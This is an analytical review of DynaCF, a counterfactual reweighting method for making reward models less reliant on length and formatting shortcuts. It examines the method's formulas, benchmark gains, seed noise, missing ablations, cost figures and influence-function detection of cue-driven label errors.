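DynaCF, which Liu, Miao and colleagues published in June 2026, rewrites responses to get information that the loss cannot provide. It strips surface features such as headings and filler from the chosen response, scores the stripped version with the current reward model, and measures how much the margin over the rejected response changes. If removing a few headings eliminates much of that margin, the model's scoring of the pair probably depends on formatting, so DynaCF gives the pair less weight in that training step.

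The stripped version is a *counterfactual response*, a rewrite that changes a surface cue and is meant to keep the content. DynaCF uses these rewrites only to set the weight on the original pair's loss, not as training pairs.

### Building and filtering the rewrites

The rewrites come from fixed rules that target length, formatting, verbosity and tone. Liu, Miao and colleagues use three sets of rules, because an edit that is harmless in conversation can break a proof or a program.

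| Profile | What the rules do | Minimum token overlap | Must keep all numbers | Maximum rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (chat and safety) | Remove Markdown, headings, bullets and numbering; cut repetition, summaries and filler; neutralise confident, flattering or formulaic phrases; shorten the response if it is much longer than the rejected one | 0.55 | No | 4 |
| Math | Remove greetings, preambles, headings and emphasis; neutralise tone; leave equations, reasoning steps and the final answer alone | 0.85 | Yes | 4 |
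| Code | Trim prose around the code; remove obvious or wordy comments, stock introductions, unsupported efficiency claims and some test examples; tidy blank lines | 0.75 | Yes | 6 |

DynaCF then discards any rewrite that is empty, is identical to the original, shares too few tokens with it, or drops a number from a math or code response.

Token overlap is a crude test of meaning. A rewrite that only deletes text can lose up to about 45% of a chat response and still pass. The deleted text could include the word "not", or the dose of a medicine, since the number check doesn't apply to chat. The limit also means that DynaCF never tests a change in length as large as those in RM-Bench, where concise chat answers are almost 90% shorter than detailed plain ones.

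If no rewrite survives the filter, DynaCF sets the pair's sensitivity to zero and leaves its weight at 1, to avoid penalising a pair without a reliable test. The rules can remove almost nothing from a short, plain chosen response, so the pair usually keeps its full weight. This is useful because many counter-shortcut pairs have chosen responses like that. But the weight also partly reflects how much removable text a response contains, which has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

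Liu, Miao and colleagues train on a dataset of 40,476 human-annotated comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). About a fifth of it is multilingual and covers 13 languages, of which Chinese is the most common. Rules that replace stock phrases need a list of phrases for each language, and the one phrase that Liu, Miao and colleagues quote, "here is the solution", is English. If the rules seldom apply to Korean or Polish responses, those pairs keep full weight and gain influence relative to the English ones, even if the model relies on shortcuts to judge them.

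### From margins to a weight

Let $m_i$ be the margin of pair $i$ under the current model. Suppose the pair has $K$ valid rewrites, and let $m_{i,k}$ be the margin when rewrite $k$ takes the place of the chosen response and the rejected response stays the same. The counterfactual sensitivity is the average shift in the margin plus a penalty for reversed preferences:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lvert m_i-m_{i,k}\rvert+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[m_{i,k}<0]$$

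The indicator $\mathbf{1}[m_{i,k}<0]$ is 1 if the model scores the rewrite below the rejected response and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the flip penalty. The weight is

$$w_i=\max\bigl(w_{\min},\;1-\gamma s_i\bigr)$$

This weight multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss of the original pair.

Liu, Miao and colleagues set the strength $\gamma$ to 1.0 and the minimum weight $w_{\min}$ to 0.1, so a pair's weight falls to the minimum once its sensitivity reaches 0.9.

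Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.0 and its four rewrites have margins of 0.8, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.9. The shifts are 0.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.1, which average 0.45. One of the four rewrites has a negative margin, so an illustrative flip penalty of 0.2 adds 0.05. The sensitivity is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.5 and reduces the pair's loss from 0.313 to 0.157.

About two thirds of that sensitivity comes from the third rewrite. That rewrite alone would have lowered the weight to its floor. Without it, the mean shift would be 0.23 and the weight 0.77. Averaging therefore dilutes a strong dependence on a single cue, and adding more rules that have little effect on a response dilutes it further.

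For the first 5% of training steps, every pair has a weight of 1, because the model's early sensitivities are too noisy to use. Training makes one pass through at most 40,476 pairs in batches of 32, so this period lasts at most about 63 steps, or 2,000 pairs. After that, DynaCF uses the current model to compute a weight for each pair in the batch.

The weights are dynamic in a limited sense. The rules are fixed, so a pair's rewrites stay the same throughout training and only their scores change. In a single pass, each pair appears once and gets one weight, which depends on how far training has progressed by then. A pair that appears early affects training before the model's shortcuts become clearer.

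### How the weight responds to a shortcut

We can see the effect of this feedback in the four-group illustration, where the quality coefficient was 1.39 and the length coefficient was 1.10 without weights. Giving every pair with a longer chosen response a weight $w$ left the quality coefficient at 1.39 and changed the length coefficient to $b=1.10+\log w$.

DynaCF's length rule applies to just those pairs. Suppose that shortening a response removes the whole difference in length and nothing else, that no other rule applies, and that there is no flip penalty. The chosen response then loses $b$ in reward, so the sensitivity is $b$ and the weight is $1-b$. Training settles where

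$$b=1.10+\log(1-b)$$

which gives a length coefficient of 0.47 and a weight of 0.53. The same calculation gives the other rows below:

| Weighting | Quality coefficient | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| DynaCF, rewrite removes half the length difference | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| DynaCF, rewrite removes all of it | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| DynaCF, rewrite removes all of it, flip penalty of 0.2 | 1.59 | 0.40 |

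A fixed weight of 0.1 on the same pairs reversed the bias, giving a length coefficient of −1.20. DynaCF avoids this because its weight rises again as the model relies less on length. For the same reason, it can't remove the shortcut completely. If the length coefficient were zero, every weight would be 1, and the unweighted data would push the coefficient back towards 1.10. Doubling $\gamma$ only lowers the length coefficient from 0.47 to 0.28.

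These figures assume that training continues until the forces balance, but a single pass through the data may end before then. At least in this simple setting, DynaCF weakens a shortcut and then holds it at a lower level.

### The weight depends on the scale of the rewards

Several weaknesses follow from the formulas. They are deductions, and experiments would have to show how much each one matters in practice.

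Doubling all the model's rewards in the worked example would leave its ranking of responses unchanged but raise the mean shift from 0.45 to 0.9. The sensitivity would then be 0.95, and the weight would fall from 0.5 to the floor of 0.1. Halving the rewards instead would raise the weight to 0.73. The sensitivity score therefore depends on both how much the model relies on surface cues and the scale of its rewards.

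The Bradley-Terry loss does little to constrain that scale. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by a number above 1 lowers the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for losses that use graded judgements such as "slightly better" and "much better". If some solution puts every training example in the right grade, the problem has unbounded solutions unless the loss includes a regularization term.

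Real data contains contradictory labels, which keep the rewards finite, but margins still tend to widen as a model becomes more confident. Liu, Miao and colleagues also train without weight decay, a common way to keep a network's parameters small.

If rewards grow during the run, a pair that appears late will get a lower weight than it would have early on, even if the model relies on surface cues to the same relative extent. With enough growth, almost every pair with a valid rewrite would get the minimum weight. The weights would then only distinguish responses with removable text from those without it, which a developer could do before training.

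The same shift in margin also changes the predicted probability of the rater's choice by different amounts, depending on where the margin starts. A drop from 1.0 to 0.1 lowers the probability from 73% to 52%, while a drop from 5.0 to 4.1 lowers it only from 99.3% to 98.4%. Both pairs get the minimum weight because both shifts are 0.9. This has little effect on the second pair, whose gradient is already close to zero.

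Dividing each shift by a running average of margin size would remove the dependence on scale, much as NormBT's running mean does for representation distance. Another option is to measure the shift in predicted probability, which cannot exceed 1.

### Only the chosen response is rewritten

Both margins in the shift $m_i-m_{i,k}$ subtract the same rejected reward, so the shift equals the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of its rewrite. The rejected response affects the weight only through the flip penalty and through the rule that DynaCF shortens a response only when it is much longer than the other one in the pair.

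But whether a cue explains a preference depends on both responses. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the reward for each heading, and a rater picks a response with two headings over one with six. Formatting favours the rejected response by 1.2, so this is a counter-shortcut pair, and training on it would reduce the reward the model gives for headings. If DynaCF's only rewrite removes the two headings from the chosen response, and the preference doesn't flip, that response's reward falls by 0.6 and DynaCF cuts the pair's weight to 0.4.

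The length condition prevents this mistake for length, but Liu, Miao and colleagues list no similar condition for formatting, verbosity or tone. Applying each rule to both responses would fix the problem. Removing all eight headings would then raise the margin by 1.2, showing that the cue had worked against the rater's choice. But the developer would have to score twice as many rewrites, and the weight would have to account for the direction of the shift.

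A reward model can also learn shortcuts from rejected responses. If these often contain apologies or hedges, the model can learn to penalise those phrases regardless of the content. DynaCF doesn't examine rejected responses for such cues, so the pair may keep its full weight. The rules also don't cover cues beyond presentation, such as agreement with the user's opinion or the recognisable style of a particular chat model.

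DynaCF also mostly takes cues away, whereas a policy trained to maximise the reward is more likely to add them, for example by padding a short answer. DynaCF's score does not measure how the reward model would respond to such additions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, found that removing an attribute from responses that have it can have a substantially different effect from adding it to responses that don't.

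### Flips that are not flips

The penalty term counts a flip whenever a rewrite scores below the rejected response, even if the original did too. In that case the preference hasn't reversed, because the model's ranking was already the opposite of the rater's.

For example, a pair might have a margin of −0.8 and four rewrites with margins of −0.9, −0.7, −1.0 and −0.8. The mean shift is only 0.1, so the model is barely sensitive to the edits, but all four rewrites count as flips. With a flip penalty of 0.2, the weight is 0.7. A correctly ranked pair with a margin of +0.8 and the same shifts would have a weight of 0.9.

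For misranked pairs, then, the penalty works much like the small-loss principle, which treats disagreement between the model and the rater as a sign of a wrong label. This can help, as it did in the four-group illustration. There, the rater had chosen the worse, longer response in every misranked pair with valid rewrites, and penalising those pairs raised the quality coefficient from 1.39 to 1.59.

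The penalty does harm when the model misranks a pair that the rater labeled correctly. A counter-shortcut pair whose chosen response is short and plain is not penalized, because it has no valid rewrite. But if the model scores a wrong answer with ten headings above a correct answer with one because of the shortcut, the penalty reduces how much the pair can correct that error.

The effect is moderate at $\lambda = 0.2$, but at $\lambda = 0.8$ the misranked pair above would receive the floor weight. The paper's table of training settings gives values for $\gamma$, the floor and the unweighted share of steps, but not for the flip penalty. Anyone reproducing DynaCF from that table would have to guess whether its flip term is a minor correction or a strong filter against misranked pairs.

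If a flip counted only when the original margin is positive and the rewrite's margin is negative, the penalty would apply only to real reversals. This change would also remove the accidental protection against wrong labels, so both versions are worth testing.

### When a rewrite removes something useful

DynaCF assumes that a rewrite keeps everything that makes the response good. If the rewrite removes something the rater valued, a reward model that has correctly learned to reward it will score the rewrite lower, and DynaCF will treat the drop as evidence of a shortcut.

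The code data, which makes up 21.9% of the dataset, contains a likely case of this. Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited annotators with software engineering experience and told them to consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. One of DynaCF's rules removes comments that look obvious or wordy but keeps warnings and notes about edge cases. If an annotator preferred a program partly for its clear comments, the pair may lose weight because the model learned what the annotators were told to judge.

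Other code rules need judgements that are hard to reduce to a text pattern. One removes "unsupported" claims about efficiency, but checking whether an algorithm runs in linear time requires analysing the algorithm, and the user may have asked about its running time. Another removes test examples when they are a surface cue and not part of the core logic.

Each annotator in the dataset wrote a one- or two-sentence justification, so a researcher could check whether the code pairs with the lowest weights are often the ones whose annotators praised the comments or explanations.

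Even a rewrite that preserves the content can change more than the feature it targets. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking GPT-4o to rewrite each review to switch whether it began with one. The first letter should have almost no effect on the reward. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with their rewrites made an opening vowel seem to lower the reward, and the error grew with the number of typos. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite.

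Reber and colleagues addressed this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the opening vowel, then comparing the two rewritten versions. In that example, both versions had corrected spelling and both scored −5.6. They show that this method removes the bias if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the reward separately from the target attribute.

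DynaCF's rules are less likely to correct spelling by accident, but they have other side effects. Almost every deletion also shortens the response, so a reward model that responds only to length will appear sensitive to headings and filler too. This hardly matters for the weight, since length, headings and filler are all surface cues. A more serious problem arises if deleting a sentence leaves the text disjointed and the model lowers its reward for that reason.

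Rewriting twice can't easily correct for this, because a deletion rule cannot restore what it deleted. A language model could, at modest cost. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that rate, rewriting all of DynaCF's training pairs would cost roughly $100 per cue, though longer responses would cost more. A harder problem is that rewriting twice estimates an average effect over many responses, while DynaCF needs a reliable score for each pair.

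### Does the gradient pass through the weight?

Xie and colleagues block the gradient through NormBT's weight with a stop-gradient operator. DynaCF's pseudocode computes the weight, multiplies the loss by it and takes the gradient of the result, without marking the weight as a constant.

The worked example shows how much depends on this detail. Write the pair's weighted loss as $w\ell$, where $\ell=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary loss. Above the floor, and with $\gamma=1$, its gradient is

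$$\nabla(w\ell)=w\,\nabla\ell-\ell\,\nabla s$$

The first term, which is the intended one, widens the margin with a force of 0.5 × 0.269, or 0.134. The second term appears only if the gradient passes through the weight. It raises the reward of the original response and lowers the rewards of its plainer rewrites, which increases the sensitivity with a force of 0.313, more than twice that of the first term.

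Liu, Miao and colleagues report that DynaCF has an overhead of 12 to 13% over standard training, which suggests that they did block this gradient. With their memory-saving set-up, training on a response probably takes three to four times as much computation as scoring it. Scoring one rewrite per pair would then add about 12 to 17%, while passing gradients through that rewrite would add about 50%.

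This estimate is rough, and low overhead could also mean that few pairs had any valid rewrites. Either way, the average pair probably had at most about one scored rewrite, far below the limits of four and six.

If the weight is a constant, DynaCF doesn't directly train the model to give a response and its rewrite the same reward; the model just learns less from the pair. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests reward models on altered inputs, uses a similar signal more directly. It adds a penalty when the model scores an input and its paraphrase differently. This penalty reduces the sensitivity, whereas a gradient passing through DynaCF's weight would increase it. The penalty also depends on the quality of the paraphrases. Machine-learning models wrote them, and only small manual checks support the assumption that they kept the meaning.

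## How strong is the evidence for DynaCF?

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested DynaCF on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open language models from Alibaba with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They turned each into a reward model twice, once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and once with DynaCF's weights. All four runs made one pass through HelpSteer3-Preference and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to its layers. These are the accuracies in percent:

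| Benchmark | 4B: plain loss | 4B: DynaCF | Change | 8B: plain loss | 8B: DynaCF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Normal | 74.4 | 78.2 | +3.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 | +1.4 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | +8.7 | 49.8 | 54.4 | +4.6 |
| RewardBench 2 overall | 63.5 | 66.1 | +2.6 | 67.9 | 68.0 | +0.1 |

Accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy split hardly changed at either model size. The 4B model's overall RM-Bench score rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. If that score is the average of the three splits, as is standard, Easy accuracy was about 91% in both 4B runs.

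*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the plain average of the scores in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers.

DynaCF's biggest improvement is on Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, but even there the 4B model's accuracy only rose from below chance to chance level.

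### Could the gains be noise?

Each score in Liu, Miao and colleagues' ablation tables probably comes from a single run. The tables have one number per setting and no error bars, and the list of training settings includes neither seeds nor repeated runs. Two runs of the same training recipe give different scores, because the random seed changes the order of the pairs and the starting values of the new parameters.

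Wang and colleagues trained their plain Gemma 2 9B reward model with five seeds, which gives an estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on Normal, 1.2 on Hard and 0.8 on RewardBench 2. For the difference between two single runs, the standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large, or 1.1, 1.7 and 1.1 points. The 4B model's gains are roughly three, five and two times these values. The 8B model's gain on Hard is 2.7 times the corresponding value, but its gains on Normal and RewardBench 2 are no larger than one would expect from changing the seed.

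This yardstick may overstate the evidence for DynaCF. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reweighted models varied more than plain ones, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on Hard. If DynaCF runs vary that much, the 8B model's 4.6-point gain is only 1.7 times the typical difference. Changing the seed could affect DynaCF more than the plain loss, because the order of the pairs also affects their weights. LoRA training can also be noisy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studies a different task, reports that changing only the seed moved LoRA results by about twice the usual error bar.

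The benchmarks also add sampling error. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, has only 129 chat prompts, yet chat counts for a quarter of the score. A rough calculation from the number of prompts in each domain gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points for a Hard score. When two models are compared, the error in the difference is usually smaller than their separate errors combined, because both are tested on the same prompts.

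The 4B model's gain on Hard is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the 8B model's probably isn't either. The other 8B results provide almost no evidence of an improvement.

### Why did Normal accuracy rise?

A reward model that simply stopped using style should gain on Hard, lose on Easy and stay about the same on Normal. Patterning had almost exactly this effect in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, with a gain of 14.2 points on Hard, a loss of 14.0 on Easy and a loss of 1.5 on Normal. DynaCF's 4B model gained on both Hard and Normal and lost almost nothing on Easy, which reduced reliance on style can't fully explain.

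We can use odds to roughly separate DynaCF's effect on style bias from its general improvement. With the plain loss, the 4B model's odds of ranking the right answer first were 2.9 to 1 on Normal pairs and 0.7 to 1 on Hard pairs, so unfavourable style divided the odds by 4.1. With DynaCF, it divided them by 3.6. For the 8B model, this factor fell from 3.3 to 3.0. DynaCF therefore seems to reduce the influence of style modestly, and much of the gain on Hard pairs comes from whatever also improved results on Normal pairs.

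The weights may have helped the model learn about quality. Pairs that keep their margin after headings and filler are removed gain relative influence, and the model may learn the most about content from these pairs. The flip penalty may also filter out some wrong labels.

A second possibility is that the paired answers don't quite match in style. In RM-Bench's chat domain, the wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones in both detailed styles, so a model with a weaker preference for length would do better on these Normal pairs without better understanding the content. But this can't account for much of a gain in mathematics or code, where the right and wrong answers have nearly equal lengths. Comparing the gain on Normal pairs that differ little in length with the gain on those that differ more would show how much this matters.

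The third explanation is that DynaCF changes the mix of training data. Its rules probably remove more from HelpSteer3's code pairs, whose responses average 2,101 characters, than from its multilingual pairs, whose responses average 1,157. DynaCF may therefore shift influence from code to multilingual pairs, even if it can't identify individual spurious pairs.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues show how much the choice of subset can matter. They trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on different parts of HelpSteer3, using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that takes account of how strongly raters preferred the chosen response:

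| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 94.0 | 82.1 | 52.2 |
| Multilingual only | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| English subsets (general, STEM and code) | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
| All subsets | 89.4 | 84.3 | 71.9 |

Training on only multilingual pairs instead of only code pairs, with no debiasing method, raised accuracy by 27.8 points on Hard and 3.3 on Normal. A much smaller shift in the mix could match DynaCF's gains, but the effect of a partial shift is hard to predict from these results. Removing only the code pairs from the full dataset lowered Hard accuracy from 71.9% to 69.3%, although the single-subset results would suggest an increase.

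### The safety scores

For the 8B model, DynaCF raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 2.9 points while the overall score rose by 0.1. Since the overall score is an average of six domains, scores in the other five must have fallen by about half a point on average. On RM-Bench, the 4B model with DynaCF scored 88.7% on safety, compared with 71.2% on chat, 69.2% on mathematics and 63.4% on code.

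These gains are surprising because a reward model can learn little about safety from HelpSteer3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation.

The safety score may have risen because the right answer to a safety prompt is often a refusal. Malik and colleagues' safety questions typically offer one response that declines the request and three that comply. Refusals tend to be short and plain, so a reward model that gives less weight to length and formatting would choose them more often. The score would then rise even if the model were no better at recognising dangerous requests.

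RM-Bench could test this, because its safety domain has 284 dangerous requests and 157 harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model that had learned to tell the two apart would be more accurate on both. If DynaCF had merely raised the scores of refusals, accuracy on the harmless requests would fall, at least when the two responses had the same style.

### Do smaller models benefit more?

The 4B model gained more than the 8B model on every measure in the main table. It would be natural to conclude that smaller models rely more on shortcuts and so have more to gain. But the two set-ups also differ in other ways:

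| Setting | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 16 | 96 |
| LoRA scaling parameter (alpha) | 32 | 128 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The rank limits how complex a change LoRA can make to each layer. At rank 16, the 4B model may learn subtle signs of quality less well and rely more on easy cues such as length. The rank would then weaken its plain baseline on Hard, and DynaCF would have more to correct.

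The length limit could also matter. HelpSteer3 conversations average 2,638 characters before the response, but some run to 2,000 words, or roughly 2,700 tokens of English. The longest exceed the 4B model's limit before the response begins. If the training code drops such pairs, the two models learn from different data. If it cuts off the end of the text, the 4B model's training data is missing part or all of the responses.

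The two models' rewards may also differ in scale. If the 8B model produces larger rewards, more of its pairs will be stuck at the minimum weight. Training the 4B model with the 8B model's rank and length limit would remove the two most obvious differences.

### What the ablations add

An ablation repeats an experiment with one component changed or removed. Liu, Miao and colleagues ran theirs on the 4B model, with these results:

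| Version | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 overall |
|---|---|---|
| Full DynaCF, with weights starting after 5% of steps | 73.1 | 66.1 |
| Weights start immediately | 72.0 | 65.2 |
| Weights start after 2.5% of steps | 72.7 | 65.7 |
| Weights start after 10% of steps | 72.4 | 65.4 |
| Also trains on rewrites, with a loss factor of 0.1 | 72.6 | 65.7 |
| Also trains on rewrites, with a loss factor of 0.3 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
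| Default rules for all pairs | 71.5 | |
| Default and mathematics rules | 72.3 | |
| Default and code rules | 72.0 | |
| Sensitivity scores fixed before training | 66.4 | |
| Plain loss | 69.0 | 63.5 |

The most informative result is that DynaCF with scores fixed before training does 6.7 points worse than full DynaCF and 2.6 points worse than the plain loss. Uneven weights therefore don't help by themselves and can do harm. This is some evidence against the idea that DynaCF works only because smaller weights make training gentler.

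The result is weaker evidence that weights have to be dynamic. If the fixed scores came from the model before training, they measured how headings and filler changed its arbitrary initial rewards, because the part that outputs the reward had not yet learned any preferences or shortcuts. A fairer test would train a plain reward model first, use it to compute the scores, and keep those scores fixed while training a second model. Patterning fixes its weights before the final training run and still reduces reliance on style.

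The other differences are much smaller. Waiting for 5% of the steps before applying the weights beats waiting for 2.5% by 0.4 points on RM-Bench, although the two runs differ in only about 1,000 of the 40,000 pairs. In Wang and colleagues' five plain runs, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.7 points. If four equally good settings varied this much, the best would beat their average by about 0.7 points through luck alone. Luck could have raised full DynaCF's 73.1% in the same way if Liu, Miao and colleagues used the benchmark scores to choose its settings.

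The 5% setting also does better on both versions of RewardBench, but this is limited extra evidence because the same trained models produced all three sets of scores, and a lucky training run will tend to score well on every benchmark.

Liu, Miao and colleagues plot results for different minimum weights and weighting strengths, and report that moderate values work best. A small positive minimum did better than no minimum, which fits the earlier argument for down-weighting pairs instead of deleting them, but these differences have no error bars either.

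In the rule ablation, adding the mathematics and code rules to the default ones raised the overall score by 1.6 points. More than half of this gain came from safety, even though the added rules only change the weights of mathematics and code pairs. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points in safety, 1.3 in mathematics, 0.8 in chat and 0.6 in code. Liu, Miao and colleagues sensibly conclude that rewrites should respect the structure of each domain, but the gains in mathematics and code are small enough to be noise. The gain in safety suggests either that safety accuracy varies a lot from run to run or that changing the weights in one domain has broad side effects.

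Training on the rewrites as well as using them to set the weights lowered the scores, and the larger loss factor lowered them more. One likely reason is that some rewrites remove something useful, so the rewritten response is no longer better than the rejected one. Using such a rewrite only to set the weights reduces its pair's weight, but training on it also adds a wrong label. Both versions still scored well above the plain loss. Because both also used DynaCF's weights, these results don't show how well the rewrites would work as ordinary extra data without the weights.

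### Missing controls

Liu, Miao and colleagues' comparison with the plain loss shows that DynaCF changed the model. It doesn't show that the change came from finding pairs that the model fits through shortcuts. A few more runs on the same data could separate the possible explanations:

| Additional run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| DynaCF with its weights shuffled among the pairs in each batch | Whether it matters which pairs get the low weights |
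| DynaCF with its weights shuffled only within each HelpSteer3 subset | Whether a shift between subsets explains the gain |
| Plain loss with a lower learning rate | Whether smaller updates explain the gain |
| Weights based only on how much text the rules remove | Whether the current model's scores add anything to the text rules |
| Rewrites as extra training pairs, with every weight equal to 1 | Whether ordinary data augmentation works as well |
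| NormBT or another debiasing method | Whether DynaCF improves on simpler alternatives |

The first run is the most important. Shuffling within a batch keeps the average and spread of the weights exactly the same, so it controls for gentler training more precisely than a lower learning rate would. If shuffled weights gave most of the gain, the counterfactual rewrites would be unnecessary. The second run matters nearly as much because HelpSteer3's subsets differ greatly.

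Comparing DynaCF with published reward models cannot replace these runs, because the published models learned from other data. Malik and colleagues list two Skywork-Reward-V2 models that use the same Qwen3 base models as DynaCF and score 75.5% and 78.4% on RewardBench 2, about 10 points above DynaCF at each size. But their makers curated 26 million preference pairs, over 600 times as many as HelpSteer3 contains. The gap shows how much can be gained from more and better data, but not which training loss is better.

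As of early October 2026, four months after the DynaCF paper, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the method or used it as a baseline. In work published in September, Wang and colleagues compared patterning with SteerRM, which edits a trained reward model's internal features, and called SteerRM the closest published comparator.

### What the cost figures measure

Liu, Miao and colleagues calculate DynaCF's overhead of 12 to 13% from throughput, measured in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs) per hour. Throughput fell from 132.4 with the plain loss to 118.7 with DynaCF for the 4B model, a ratio of 1.12, and from 109.6 to 96.8 for the 8B model, a ratio of 1.13.

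Throughput measures how fast the hardware works, while the total cost also depends on how much work there is. DynaCF adds work because the model has to score the rewrites. What the ratio of 1.12 means depends on which operations Liu, Miao and colleagues counted:

- If they counted only the operations needed to train on the original pairs, DynaCF gets through the same pairs 12% more slowly. The ratio is then the increase in running time.
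- If they counted every operation, the ratio leaves out the additional work. Suppose scoring the rewrites adds 30% more operations. The run would then take 1.30 × 1.12, or about 1.45 times as long.

The paper describes scoring the rewrites as the main source of overhead, which fits the first reading better. The earlier inferences that few rewrites were scored per pair and that the gradient does not pass through the weights also depend on that reading.

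The unit is probably wrong too, since the figures make sense per second but not per hour. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a prompt and response totalling 1,000 tokens takes about 24 trillion operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. At 132.4 trillion operations an hour, training would cover only five or six responses an hour, and a single pass over HelpSteer3 would take more than a year. Correcting the unit would leave the ratios unchanged, but a reader would still need the running time of both versions on the same hardware, and the average number of rewrites scored per pair, to know how much extra time and computation DynaCF needs.

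## Can a small trusted set show which pairs to down-weight?

DynaCF can only test for cues that its rules can remove. A developer can avoid this limit with a *trusted set*, a small collection of preference pairs whose labels the developer believes, for instance because experts checked them. If giving a training pair more weight makes the reward model worse at predicting the trusted labels, that pair is a candidate for a smaller weight. The developer doesn't have to identify the cue, but the trusted pairs have to contain evidence against it.

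### Estimating the effect of one pair

Testing each pair directly would mean retraining the reward model without it, which takes 15,000 training runs for 15,000 pairs. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each pair.

1. Train the model until its average loss reaches a minimum. At that point the gradients of all the pairs cancel out.
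2. Give pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. Its gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is no longer fully cancelled, so the parameters $\theta$ shift. They shift further in directions where the training loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply. With $H$ for the matrix of these curvatures, the shift is $d\theta/d\varepsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$.
3. Multiply the shift by the slope of the trusted set's loss $L$. This gives the pair's influence:

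$$I_i=-\nabla L^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

A positive influence means extra weight on the pair would raise the trusted loss, so the pair is harmful. The developer can give it less weight, delete it or swap its label. Patterning uses a related measure called susceptibility.

The four-group illustration shows how much the result depends on the trusted set. For its unweighted model, which rewards both quality and length, we can work out each group's influence exactly. The columns describe the chosen response, and the numbers are the change in average trusted loss per unit of extra weight, where the whole training set has a weight of 1:

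| Trusted set | Better and longer | Better and shorter | Worse and longer | Worse and shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, better response longer in half the pairs | −0.06 | −1.07 | +1.43 | +0.77 |
| Correct labels, better response always longer | −0.13 | 0 | 0 | +1.54 |
| Same raters, same mix of pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same raters, only pairs where they chose the longer response | −0.10 | +0.57 | −0.76 | +1.23 |
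| Same raters, only pairs where they chose the shorter response | +0.31 | −1.71 | +2.29 | −3.69 |

The first trusted set works as intended. It marks both kinds of wrong label as harmful and rates the counter-shortcut pairs as the most helpful. Every label in the second set is also correct, but because quality and length always agree there, it cannot flag the errors that length caused. The third set flags nothing because its gradient matches that of the training data, which is zero at the minimum. The fourth set marks the worse-and-longer pairs as helpful and the counter-shortcut pairs as harmful.

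We can therefore learn little about shortcuts from results on random label noise. A second group of raters can correct most random errors, because two people seldom make the same mistake on the same pair. But if the second group also likes long answers, it will repeat the errors that length caused, and the labels in the trusted set will match those errors.

Even the first set gives better-and-longer pairs a slightly negative influence, so using it would not reduce their weight. Influence on a trusted set mainly helps find wrong labels caused by a cue. It doesn't identify correctly labelled pairs that the model fits through the cue.

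### Planted length and sycophancy errors

The most direct test on shortcuts comes from Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and planted labelling errors that followed a cue. For length, they picked 20% of the pairs and made the longer response the chosen one wherever it wasn't already, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each response was from 1 to 5, then flipped the labels where the chosen response was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one. This changed 4.17% of all labels.

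They trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B on each altered dataset and ranked the training pairs by influence. The trusted set for length had 2,629 pairs with a shorter chosen response, and the one for sycophancy had 171 pairs with a less sycophantic chosen response. The scores below are areas under the detection curve (AUC), which give the chance that a randomly picked flipped pair ranks as more suspect than a randomly picked unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5.

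| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trusted set | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low predicted probability of the given label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the trusted pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The second detector, which flags high-loss pairs as methods for noisy labels do, did only a little better than guessing on errors that follow a cue. At the same false-alarm rate, influence also found more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

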